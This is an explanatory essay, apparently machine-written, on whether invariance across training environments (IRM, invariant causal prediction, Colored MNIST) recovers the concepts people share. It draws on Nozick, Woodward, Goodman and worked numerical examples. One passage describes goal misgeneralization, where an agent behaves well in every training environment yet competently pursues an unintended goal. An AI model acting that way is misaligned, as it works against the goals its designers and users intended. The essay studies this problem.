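# Does invariance across environments pick out the concepts people share?

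## Environments, stable features and shared concepts

Invariance across environments is a criterion for choosing which features of its input a machine-learning system should rely on. A system that learns from labelled examples picks up whatever helps to predict the label, which often includes things that nobody would count as part of what the label means. Some researchers have therefore proposed collecting the same kind of data under several different conditions and letting the system use only those features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. This has practical appeal, since such a system ought to keep working in new conditions. It also has a more philosophical appeal, because these stable features look like good candidates for what people had in mind when they chose the label.

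*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) popularized the standard thought experiment, in which an image classifier learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier can do well by labeling green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one but 90% in the other, the association between cows and grass is strong in both but not stable. The example assumes that the association between cows and their shape is the same in both countries. A classifier that may use only stable associations would therefore have to drop the grass and keep the shape.

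In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and in one case "mammal", but never "cow".

### Environments and spurious features

An environment, which many papers call a domain, is one data source or set of conditions under which the same inputs and target are recorded. The two countries are environments, and so are two hospitals or two camera positions. Beery and colleagues used images from cameras that biologists had fixed in the wild, where each location has its own unchanging background. Their classifier misidentified the animal in 19% of new images from its training locations and in 41% of images from other locations in the same region.

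Some environments differ only in how often each kind of example appears. Reweighting makes a new environment by changing how much each existing kind of example counts. For instance, weighting the first country's cows on grass by 1.125 and its other cows by 0.5 gives the second country's mix (80 × 1.125 = 90 and 20 × 0.5 = 10). Reweighting can't add new kinds of example, so reweighting photographs of cows can't produce a pencil sketch of one.

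In most datasets, the environments are already mixed together. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digit images. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test fairer in one sense, but it discards the record of what changed from writer to writer, which is the only information in the data that could show which features are stable.

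Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), searches the prediction rules that a model can express for the one with the lowest average error over the pooled examples. The average doesn't take into account where each example came from. The few cows on beaches need not correct a rule based on greenness, even though the rule gets them wrong. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a large network can learn the simple pattern that covers most of the training pictures and memorize the exceptions one by one. This brings the training error to zero, but the network does no better on new pictures of cows on beaches.

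Grass is the textbook case of a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the target in training but whose relation to the target changes in other environments. Arjovsky and colleagues use the word in this sense when they call a correlation spurious if nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The word has other senses, which are easily confused. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes "nonessential" features such as background and texture, and adds that they tend to change when the data change. That definition conflates being inessential with being unstable, and the two need not coincide.

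Machine learning papers use "spurious" in several senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and recorded the reasons, sometimes more than one per paper, given for objecting to correlations called spurious. In 44% of papers the reason was that the correlation would not generalize to new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 4% used a causal definition. So two methods that are both reported to remove spurious features may do different things.

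### Colored MNIST

Photographs of cows are hard to use for testing these ideas because nobody knows exactly how much information the shape or the grass carries. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built Colored MNIST, a dataset in which they set both amounts themselves. It has become the usual small test case, and it is built in four steps.

1. Give each digit image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
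2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the system has to predict.
3. Copy the final label, and flip the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Color the image red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

The two cues then agree with the final label this often:

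| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Training data pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

The arithmetic doesn't depend on the images themselves, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two binary features, digit (high or low) and color (red or green). When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, the rule "red means 1" is wrong on 20% of one half and 10% of the other, or 15% overall. The rule "high digit means 1" is wrong on 25%. ERM minimizes average error, so it selects the color rule.

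No rule that uses both cues is more accurate than color alone. Adding the digit could help only on images where the cues conflict. Color is right and the digit wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the pooled images, while the digit is right and color wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. The most accurate rule therefore follows color whenever the two disagree. Knowing the digit changes how confident the rule should be, but not its answer.

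In the test environment the color rule is right 10% of the time. A coin would do much better, and the digit rule is still right 75% of the time. Ten points of accuracy gained in training have cost sixty-five. (Real networks are not quite so pure in their reliance on color, but ordinary training does take them well below chance.)

Color can be distinguished from the digit because its relationship to the label changes between the training environments. Given a red image, the chance that the label is 1 is about 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, whereas given a high digit it is about 0.75 in both. An invariant predictor is a prediction rule that is the best available, given its features, in every environment at once. These features make up the model's representation, which is whatever the model computes from the input before it makes a prediction. A single set of probabilities is best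 in every environment if the representation contains only the digit, but not if it contains the color. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, searches for a representation that, like the digit, allows an invariant predictor.

The evidence against color is weaker than it looks, because it consists only of a difference in probabilities between the training environments. If we compared only the best yes-or-no answers, color would pass as invariant, since "red means 1" is the best rule from color in both training environments. That rule reverses only in the test environment, which the system never sees in training.

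All three environments are reweightings of one another. Weighting the images whose color matches their label by 1/8 and the rest by 4.5 turns the first training environment into the test environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant of the dataset that explicitly creates the link between color and label by selecting examples at different rates in each environment.

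In this construction, the digit comes before the label and helps to produce it, while the color comes after the label and copies it. Medical data can have the same structure. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The designers of the digit images also decided in advance that the digit was the real feature and the color a distraction. Someone who received the pooled images without any explanation would have good reason to think that the task was to tell red from green, with some noise. The only evidence against that reading is the split into environments, together with the designers' statement of which feature is real.

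### What people might share

In the abstract of the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues describe several datasets as exemplifying "the same concept" under different biases. The description is correct only if there is a single concept that the datasets all exemplify. Whether people share a concept depends on what counts as sharing one, which can be understood in at least three ways.

In the weakest sense, two people share the concept of a cow if they agree on labels, meaning they call the same things cows. Developers can measure this agreement easily, and they often rely on it when several people annotate the same image. But it is weak evidence that they use the same features. On photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, a person who goes by shape and a machine that goes by background give identical answers. Their answers differ only when an animal appears in an unusual setting,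 such as a cow on a beach.

A stronger requirement is agreement on which features matter, and here people differ more than they expect. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 1,800 people to compare ten common animals and ten American politicians, for example by judging whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time on average. Over most of the range of actual agreement, people guessed that about two thirds of the others would agree with them. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly all agreed that seals are slippery, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

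These results have two limits. Participants never had to sort pictures of seals from other pictures, and would presumably have done so almost unanimously. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the split over "graceful" may also be about the word rather than about seals. The study does show that people's use of the same word is poor evidence that they associate the same features with it. *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, likewise cites work arguing that words capture little of the richness of the representations behind them.

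The remaining candidate is agreement after reflection. On this view, the shared concept is whatever people would settle on once they had the relevant facts and had thought about them. People use cues that they would disown if they noticed them. A person who found that she had been telling huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture would probably say that snow had nothing to do with what she meant by "wolf". Agreement after reflection is the closest candidate to what people hope invariance will find, but it is also the hardest to measure, and people may not agree even after reflection. The United States Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of the word. A botanist calls it a fruit. The court and the botanist can know all the same facts about tomatoes and still classify them differently, because their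 classifications serve different purposes.

### From invariant to shared

To get from "this feature is stable across environments" to "this is the concept people share" takes three steps, and each can fail separately.

The step from invariant to causal has the most mathematics behind it. In Colored MNIST it holds by construction, because the stable cue also helps to produce the label. It fails in Bell and Wang's example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide reliably predicts how bright the night will be, but altering the tide would not alter the light, because the phase of the moon determines both. A system with data from many coasts and many years could find this relation perfectly stable, even though it is not causal.

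A feature can be a stable cause of a label without being part of what people mean by it. The IRM paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, one of whom argues that image classification is a causal problem because people look at the pixels and produce the label, so the pixels cause the label. If annotators work in much the same way in every environment, the relation between picture and label will be stable too. But in this sense, anything in the picture that leads an annotator to write "cow" is a cause of the label. Usually that will be the animal, though annotators who work fast through small, blurred pictures might also rely on the grass. If they did so in every country, grass would be both stable and causal, but it would not be part of what anyone means by "cow".

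The last step is to get from what one person means to what people share. Bell and Wang conclude that calling a feature spurious usually reflects the intentions of a developer or user more than any property of the data. One of their examples is a photograph of a person proudly holding up a fish. It comes from ImageNet, a large collection that gives each image a single label from a fixed list. The label is "tench", the species of the fish, and the list has no entry for "angler". A developer who works with that list will treat the person as background. The person in the picture would probably say it shows someone with a good catch. Finding the feature the developer meant would not settle which of the two descriptions other people would give.

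The same question arises for systems that act. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. This can happen even when the training reward was correct, because another goal earned nearly the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a proxy that is correlated with the intended goal in training but not afterwards, the role color plays in Colored MNIST. For instance, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to go right instead of to get the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that such failures can do more damage than a plain breakdown, because the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Training an agent under varied conditions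 is a way to give it the intended goal if invariance picks out what people mean. But if invariance picks out only whatever the designers happened not to vary, an agent could behave well in every training environment and still have learned to pursue something else.

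## Philosophical arguments that the invariant is the real

If a trained system can learn whatever its designers happened not to vary, the appeal of invariance depends on whether what stays the same is special. Robert Nozick argued in *Invariances* (2001) that staying the same under the right changes makes a fact objective, and James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that it makes a relationship causal. These claims are about the world rather than about concepts, so even if both are right, it takes a further argument to show that invariance picks out the concepts people share.

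### Objective facts and causal relations

Nozick started from three marks of an objective fact, which Lopez-Paz quotes. People can access the fact from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds whatever anyone believes, hopes or measures. Nozick thought that invariance explained all three. On his account, an objective fact is invariant under all admissible transformations, where a transformation is a systematic change in a factor such as the observer, the place or the scale of measurement.

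The model for these arguments is special relativity. Observers in steady motion relative to one another disagree about the distance and the time between two events, but they agree about a combination of the two called the interval, whose square is (speed of light × time)² − distance². Suppose one observer finds two flashes 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart. Someone who travels from the first flash to the second, at 60% of the speed of light, finds them 4 seconds apart and in the same place. For the square of the interval, the first observer calculates 5² − 3² = 16 and the second calculates 4² − 0² = 16. Nozick concluded that the interval is more objective than the distance or the time.

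Nozick extended the idea to ordinary things, such as a bottle that keeps its shape and color as we carry it about. Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, replied that a bottle also keeps its position if somebody dents or paints it. By the same reasoning, its position would be objective and its shape and color would not. McGinn also pointed out that a distance that depends on the observer's motion doesn't depend on anyone's mind. Such a distance has all three of Nozick's marks of objectivity. These objections seem right as far as they go, because invariance under some change or other is too easy to come by to make anything objective. Nozick can answer that only admissible transformations count, but then most of the argument depends on which transformations are admissible.

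Woodward was more specific about which changes matter. An intervention changes one variable from outside, in such a way that any change in a second variable happens only because the first one changed. A relationship is causal if it would still hold under at least some interventions. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms. If someone sets the dial at random and nails it in place, the reading no longer predicts storms. But if someone heats a gas in a rigid container, the pressure still rises as the ideal gas law predicts.

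Woodward separates interventions from changes in background conditions, which leave the variables in question alone. Every generalization survives some of those. One of his examples is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. That would have been just as true with Mars in a different position, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. (Stability across background conditions has its own place in the psychology of causal judgement, where The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* credits Woodward with a major influence on experiments.)

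This is awkward for machine learning, where a new environment is often only a change of background. A rule that predicts storms from barometer readings could pass the test in a hundred towns. The towns would provide the stronger test only if something in some of them moved the dials independently of the weather.

Woodward also denies that his theory reduces causation to anything simpler. An intervention is itself defined in terms of causes, so nobody can recognize an intervention without knowing some causal facts. The theory also requires that it make sense to change a variable's value for the same individual. Woodward's example of a variable that fails this condition is one with the values trout, kitten and raven, because we have no coherent idea of what changing a raven into a kitten would involve. "Cow or camel" seems to be the same type of variable. We can use the theory to work out whether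 an animal's diet affects its weight, but it explains little about what makes the animal a cow.

Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless "promote invariance as the main feature of causation". They note that the ideal gas law holds across all sorts of experimental conditions, but is hard to draw as a diagram of causes and effects because it's unclear which variables cause which. They define the full set of environments to exclude any intervention that changes the average value of the target given its direct causes. A rule based on the direct causes is therefore invariant across the set by definition. This is a reasonable way to state a theorem, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether two actual hospitals belong in the set.

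### Invariance as a test of truth

*Against All Likelihood* applies Nozick's and Woodward's ideas to machine learning. Language models learn to assign higher probability to their training text. If that text repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model would learn to say so and would be doing well by the standard of its training. A person would want to hear the same thing from newspapers, encyclopedias, teachers and friends before believing it. Lopez-Paz concludes that we should judge a statement by whether it holds up across sources and circumstances rather than by its probability under one body of text.

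He draws a detailed parallel between Nozick's picture of science and IRM, the training method he developed with Arjovsky and others. For Nozick, scientists adjust a theory, its mathematical representation, a list of transformations and a list of basic entities until they all fit together. In IRM, the environments correspond to the transformations, the learned features to the representation, and the classifier that works in every environment to the basic entity. The features and classifier together make up the theory. The most important flaw in the parallel is that Nozick's scientists can revise the list of transformations, whereas IRM takes its environments as given.

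Lopez-Paz's book *The Invariance Principle* (2026) states the idea as a maxim: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." Its publisher, Penguin Random House, describes the aim as AI that performs like people by following "human-like strategies". This aim goes further than the maxim, because a strategy can be stable and correct without being the one people use.

Lopez-Paz suggests a procedure for language models that needs no new training. Given a question, the model lists perspectives that might change the answer, answers from each one, and extracts what the answers have in common. Given a patient's symptoms, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share no common core, the model should decline to answer. Asking the same question many times and taking a majority vote wouldn't achieve the same thing, because the context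 would never change.

The proposal is a sketch with no test results, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges its limits. All the perspectives come from one model, so their agreement can't expose an error that runs throughout its training data. (A model trained on the Berlin corpus would presumably answer "Berlin" from all three medical perspectives.) With too many perspectives, what they have in common may be empty. For questions about what ought to be done, Lopez-Paz points to a different method, which simulates people from a suitable population and keeps their disagreements. That exception may need to extend to disagreements about what a word covers, because the common core of people's answers may be a concept that none of them has.

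### Which transformations are admissible

Nozick saw that invariance can't serve as a complete criterion until we specify which transformations count. He proposed that we find these by bootstrapping, starting with the phenomena and "the invariances that evolution has shaped us to notice". New facts lead us to accept new transformations, which in turn change our view of which facts are objective. For example, physicists once treated length as a property of a rigid object. When relativity introduced a wider class of transformations, length became relative to the observer's motion, and the spacetime interval replaced it as the invariant quantity.

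Hamlyn (2002), in *Robert Nozick, Invariances*, takes this to mean that the choice of transformations is an empirical matter, and ultimately one for physics. That seems a good answer for length, since a bad choice will eventually produce bad predictions. It is less helpful for a concept like cow, because physics doesn't tell us whether we still have a cow after we replace the animal with a calf, a statue or a side of beef. The evolved starting point gives some reason to expect people to begin from similar invariances, but a neural network doesn't begin there.

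The argument may also be circular. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that isolating the relevant structure of a problem is equivalent to defining the transformations that leave the problem essentially the same. On this view, someone who decides that photographs from two countries pose the same problem has already decided that any differences between the countries are irrelevant to it. They may not know what those differences are, so they can still learn something new from the method. But what they learn is a consequence of their decision, and formal results on invariance training make this dependence on the choice of environments exact.

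Federica Russo reached a similar conclusion about the social sciences in *What Invariance Is and How to Test for It* (2014), which Lopez-Paz also quotes. Researchers who can't experiment divide a population into subpopulations and check whether a relationship holds in each. Russo says there is no "golden recipe" for choosing them, because defining the population and its relevant parts is a major challenge of the research. Suppose an extra year of school raises earnings by much more in one decade than in another. This could mean that the relationship is unstable, or that researchers should never have treated the two decades as one population, and they can't tell which from the data alone. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* also expresses doubt that anyone will find a recipe for choosing the variables that act as causes.

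In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which shows how serious the problem is. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it by a certain date, say the end of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the first implies that emeralds dug up in 2031 will be green and the second that they will be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" does not set it apart from "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined by the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

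Collecting more environments doesn't remove the difficulty. "Emeralds are grue" is stable across every mine and country until the date arrives. Data from 2031 would refute it, but wouldn't refute the same claim with "grue" defined by a date in 2040. The two speakers also disagree about what counts as stable. If an emerald examined in 2030 and another first examined in 2031 are both green, the speaker who uses "green" sees no change, while the speaker who uses "grue" sees a change from grue to bleen.

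Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. If he was right, a test for invariance relies on concepts that people already share, so it can't be what picks those concepts out. Other philosophers think that green is a more natural property than grue, regardless of people's habits. They too have to choose a vocabulary before they can ask what stays the same.

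The same thing can happen with causes. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles on a line, neither of which affects the other. Say they are at positions 2 and 3. We could instead describe them by C, which is twice the first position plus the second, and D, which is the first position plus twice the second. C is then 7 and D is 8. This description loses no information, because we can calculate the positions from C and D. Moving the first particle to 0 changes one variable in the original description but both in the new one, where C drops to 3 and D to 6. To change C alone, we would have to move both particles. So whether an action is an intervention on a single variable depends on the vocabulary.

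Spirtes grants that the positions may be the right variables for particles because the particles are in different places. That reason won't work for inflation and gross domestic product, or for a person's IQ and personality, which have no separate locations. *Green and grue causal variables* extends the result to linear causal models in general and examines how far simplicity, or the possibility of intervening, can help us choose between descriptions.

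Another of Spirtes's examples partly supports Nozick's side. Researchers once measured total cholesterol, which adds together one kind that causes heart attacks (LDL) and another that prevents them (HDL). Two populations with different mixtures could show quite different relations between total cholesterol and heart disease, even if each kind had the same effect in both. That instability would be a good reason to look for better variables, so invariance can count against a vocabulary people already have, even though it can't supply one from nothing.

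### Objective facts and shared concepts

Even if someone settled which transformations are admissible, the result would be a list of objective facts, and many shared concepts might not appear on it. Thomas Nagel called the ideal of full objectivity the "view from nowhere", and Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity* describes this as a view of the world as it is, unmediated by human minds. An earlier version of the entry calls the prospects of a science with no perspective "fairly slim".

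Without human interests and institutions, there would still be dandelions, paper and sounds, but no weeds, money or rudeness. A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, so a dandelion is a weed in a lawn and a crop on a salad farm. A banknote is the same piece of paper the day after the government withdraws it, but it is no longer money. A remark that is rude to a judge may be friendly to a brother. Yet people share these concepts about as well as they share any. Shopkeepers, for example, rarely disagree about what counts as money. Money has the first two of Nozick's marks, access from many angles and agreement between people, but it lacks the third, because it depends on what people believe.

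Lopez-Paz's main example is a fact of this kind too. Paris is the capital of France because French institutions make it so. Newspapers and teachers agree about it because they all describe the same institutions, but the fact is not invariant under a transformation that changes those institutions. An invariant quantity may also not be a widely shared concept. Nozick's model of an objective quantity is the interval between two events, which most people have never heard of, while nearly everyone understands distance, which varies between reference frames.

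A defender of invariance could instead use transformations that swap one person for another but leave institutions in place. According to Hamlyn, Nozick did something like this for ethics, counting a judgement as objective partly because it stays the same when one person takes another's place. Money passes this test. But we have to say which people are interchangeable, since gardeners and botanists may disagree about weeds. The test would also need judgements from many people, and data from several countries or cameras don't necessarily include them. A concept that survives every swap is one on which those people agree, so the test would measure sharing directly rather than predicting it from something else.

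Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds offers a better reply, at least for cows. Boyd held that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Cows have hooves, four legs, a certain shape and a certain digestion because of common descent and the way their bodies develop. No single property is essential, so a cow that has lost a leg is still a cow. The same mechanism operates in every country, so the cluster should be stable across environments. If people's word "cow" tracks the cluster, a search for stable features should pick out roughly the same category as ordinary usage. Boyd also accepted that the kinds we recognize depend partly on what we need them for, but he didn't think this made them any less real.

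This reply covers only some concepts. No mechanism in plants makes weeds a kind. Social mechanisms do sustain money as a kind, but they vary between societies in ways that cow biology does not. Even for cows, the mechanisms don't determine what belongs to the kind. Cows eat grass and farmers put them where the grass is, so a mechanism also links cows to pasture. Friesians, cattle and mammals are nested groups, each stable and with its own mechanisms, and people's interests determine which one the word "cow" names.

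### Where the labels come from

A learning system always receives labels along with a cluster of properties, and which relation is stable depends partly on how people produced the labels. In the dialogue at the end of the IRM paper, two students, Eric and Irma, disagree about this. Irma recalls a lecture by the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, whose view, as Arjovsky and colleagues report it, is that the probability of the target given the input is often invariant when the input causes the target, and often varies when the target causes the input. He counted digit recognition as an example of the second case, because the writer has a digit in mind and this causes the marks on the page.

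Eric, the student who argues that pictures cause their labels, thinks most labelled datasets run the other way. As long as annotators judge alike everywhere, human judgement is the stable mechanism, and ordinary training has a good chance of finding it without using information about environments.

They can both be right, because "the label" can mean two things. Suppose someone means to write a 1 but adds a flourish, and every reader takes it for a 7. The label is 1 if it records what the writer intended and 7 if it records what readers see. In an office where people seldom write sevens, a mark like this is more often meant as a 1. So the relation between the mark and the writer's intention changes from office to office, though the relation between the mark and what readers call it may not. Colored MNIST can't settle the matter, because its designers generated the final label from the digit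 themselves.

Eric's argument is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to learn shared concepts, but it concerns the relation in the data, not the rule a network will find. The labels on photographs of cows come from human judgement too, and networks still learn to rely on the pasture. Eric and Irma admit that ordinary training can fail if the environments contain very different pictures, there are too few examples, or the model is too limited. Eric adds that if some rule makes no mistakes in any environment, driving the training error to zero may lead towards it, but that would take data from "lots of environments".

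Irma's counterexample is an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. A tumor, if there is one, affects both the X-ray and the biopsy result, and nobody works out the result from the X-ray. Suppose, for example, that at every hospital a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of patients with a tumor and 10% of patients without one. At a hospital where half of the patients scanned have tumors, a shadow means a 90% chance of a tumor. Where only a tenth do, it means a 50% chance. A model trained in the ordinary way on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals would estimate about 79%, which is wrong for both.

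Irma expects a search for invariance to help in cases like this. With these numbers, IRM would reject the shadow, because the chance of a tumor given a shadow differs between the hospitals. The chance of a shadow given a tumor is the same at both, so a method would have to look for that relation instead. If radiologists had labelled the same scans by whether they could see a shadow, the relation from picture to label would be the same at both hospitals, and ordinary training could learn it. The system would then share the radiologists' concept and miss the same one tumor in ten.

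## Theorems that recover causes from invariance

Tumors cause shadows on X-rays, so the chance of a tumor given a shadow depended on how common tumors were at each hospital. Predicting tumors from their causes would have been more stable, as long as those causes worked the same way at both hospitals. Several theorems build on this difference between causes and effects, and give conditions under which a search for stable relations finds the causes of a target variable. They are the strongest support for inferring that invariant relations are causal, though people may not mean a thing's causes when they use its name.

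### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes, plus random noise that stands for everything left out. Suppose a gardener wants to know the temperature in an unheated shed, and has two pieces of information: the temperature outside and the reading of a thermometer that hangs in the shed. Call the shed's temperature Y, the outside temperature X1 and the reading X2, all measured in degrees above or below average. A simple model has three equations:

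- X1 ← noise with variance 1
- Y ← X1 + noise with variance 1
- X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

The arrows mean that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the other way round. The outside temperature is the only direct cause of the shed's temperature, and the reading is one of its effects.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Holding a match to the thermometer replaces the equation for X2 but doesn't warm the shed. A heat wave replaces the equation for X1, and the shed warms up. Interventions can also be milder, such as making a variable noisier without fixing its value. Each combination of interventions gives a new environment.

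If no intervention changes the equation for Y, then the relation between Y and its direct causes is the same in every environment. This follows from the definitions. Inferring the causes from a stable relation is harder.

### Testing every set of variables

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), a procedure for recovering causes from invariance across environments. It requires knowing which environment each data point came from, but not which variables each environment disturbed.

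1. List every set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the target's relation to those variables is the same in every environment. In the linear version, this means that the best-fitting slopes are the same and so is the variance of the errors left over.
3. Keep the sets that pass, and report only the variables that belong to all of them.

Suppose the gardener has records from a shed on the coast, where the outside temperature has variance 1, and from a shed inland, where it has variance 9. A third shed is also on the coast but has a worse thermometer, whose error has variance 4 instead of 1. With unlimited data, the best linear predictions would be these:

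| Variables used | Coast | Inland | Coast, worse thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 10 | error variance 2 |
| Outside (X1) | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 |
| Reading (X2) | slope 0.67, error variance 0.67 | slope 0.91, error variance 0.91 | slope 0.33, error variance 1.33 |
| Both | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.8 and 0.2, error variance 0.8 |

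With only the first two sheds, the reading on its own fails the test. On the coast, the shed's temperature has variance 2 and the reading has variance 3, so the best slope for predicting temperature from the reading is 2/3. Inland the variances are 10 and 11, so the slope is 10/11. A high reading is more likely to mean real warmth inland, because the temperature swings there are much larger than the thermometer's error. The empty set fails too, because the shed's temperature varies more inland.

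The outside temperature passes the test, as it should, but so does the outside temperature together with the thermometer reading. Given the outside temperature, the shed's temperature has variance 1, and so does the thermometer's error. The best estimate of the shed's temperature is therefore halfway between the outside temperature and the reading, in any weather. ICP accepts both sets and returns the outside temperature, the only variable they share.

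The shed with the worse thermometer removes the ambiguity. There the best guess gives the reading a weight of only 0.2, so the pair of variables fails and only the outside temperature passes. Without this shed, stability gives the gardener no evidence that the reading is a worse basis for prediction than the outside temperature, because an effect that nobody has disturbed looks as stable as a cause.

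ICP avoids the mistake in the two-shed case because it reports only the variables that all the accepted sets share. A method that kept the most accurate stable set would include the thermometer, because using both variables halves the error variance. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some newer methods behave this way, dropping an effect of the target only if some environment has disturbed it. More data from the same environments won't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, that if the label shifts the spurious features in the same way in every environment, no sample is large enough to identify the invariant part.

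### What the guarantee covers

If the test in step 2 rejects a truly stable set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every variable that ICP returns is a direct cause. ICP returns only variables that belong to every accepted set, so it can return a false cause only if the test rejected the set of true causes, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds however many other sets ICP tests.

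Even when the guarantee holds, ICP may miss some or all of the causes. Suppose the gardener has only the two coastal sheds, which differ only in their thermometers. The shed's temperature has variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes. The empty set contains no variables, so ICP reports none. Disturbing an effect can rule it out as a cause, but showing that the real cause matters requires a disturbance further upstream. ICP also reports nothing if all the data come from one environment.

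Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects, provided the environments meet two conditions. They must disturb the effects enough to make any set that includes one unstable, and they must disturb the causes enough to make any set that omits one unstable. In the gardener's data, the worse thermometer meets the first condition and the inland weather meets the second.

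Even under these conditions, there is usually more than one stable set. If we add the day of the week to the outside temperature, the prediction is just as stable, because the day is irrelevant everywhere. In Patel's simulations, between 92% and 100% of such enlarged sets passed the test. The true causes are the smallest stable set. A classifier that had to be invariant could therefore still use the time of day a cow was photographed, although this would not improve its predictions.

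Peters and colleagues also prove that ICP finds every direct cause in certain linear models with Gaussian noise. For example, it is enough to intervene separately on each variable other than the target, or to have a single new environment that changes the noise in all those variables at once. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The coastal and inland sheds were enough for ICP, although only the outside temperature varied differently between them. Most later methods, however, need similar conditions. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) compares several and finds that they generally require interventions that differ enough from each other.

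All of this assumes that no environment changes the target's own equation. Suppose one shed has thick insulation, so it warms by only half a degree for each degree outside. The slope on the outside temperature is then 1 in some sheds and 0.5 in another, so ICP rejects the true cause. Often it will also reject every other set and return nothing, which is unhelpful but doesn't identify a false cause. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, even if ICP accepts a wrong set, the variables it returns will still be causes of the target, though perhaps indirect ones.

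This assumption is demanding when the target is how people apply a word. Suppose American and British annotators label pictures of food according to whether they show a biscuit. The Americans mean a soft bread roll and the British mean a hard, sweet snack. Each group uses features of the food consistently, but those features relate to the label differently in the two countries, so a search for stable relations would discard them. Invariance can find a shared concept in this way only if people in the different environments already share it.

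### How well the test works in practice

The 95% guarantee also depends on a test that has the stated error rate, which is hard to achieve outside linear models. Patel tried several tests on simulated data in which the true causes were known. At a nominal error rate of 5%, two natural designs rejected the true causes 49% and 100% of the time, even when the underlying relation was linear. The test that Patel adopted rejected them 6% to 9% of the time. Large differences between environments make them informative, but they also put the data in different ranges, which can lead a test to reject a relation that hasn't changed.

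Peters and colleagues tried ICP on yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples made up one environment and the altered strains the other. For each possible cause, they held back the strain that lacked that gene to check the answer. ICP returned eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check. The researchers counted a pair as correct if deleting the first gene moved the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

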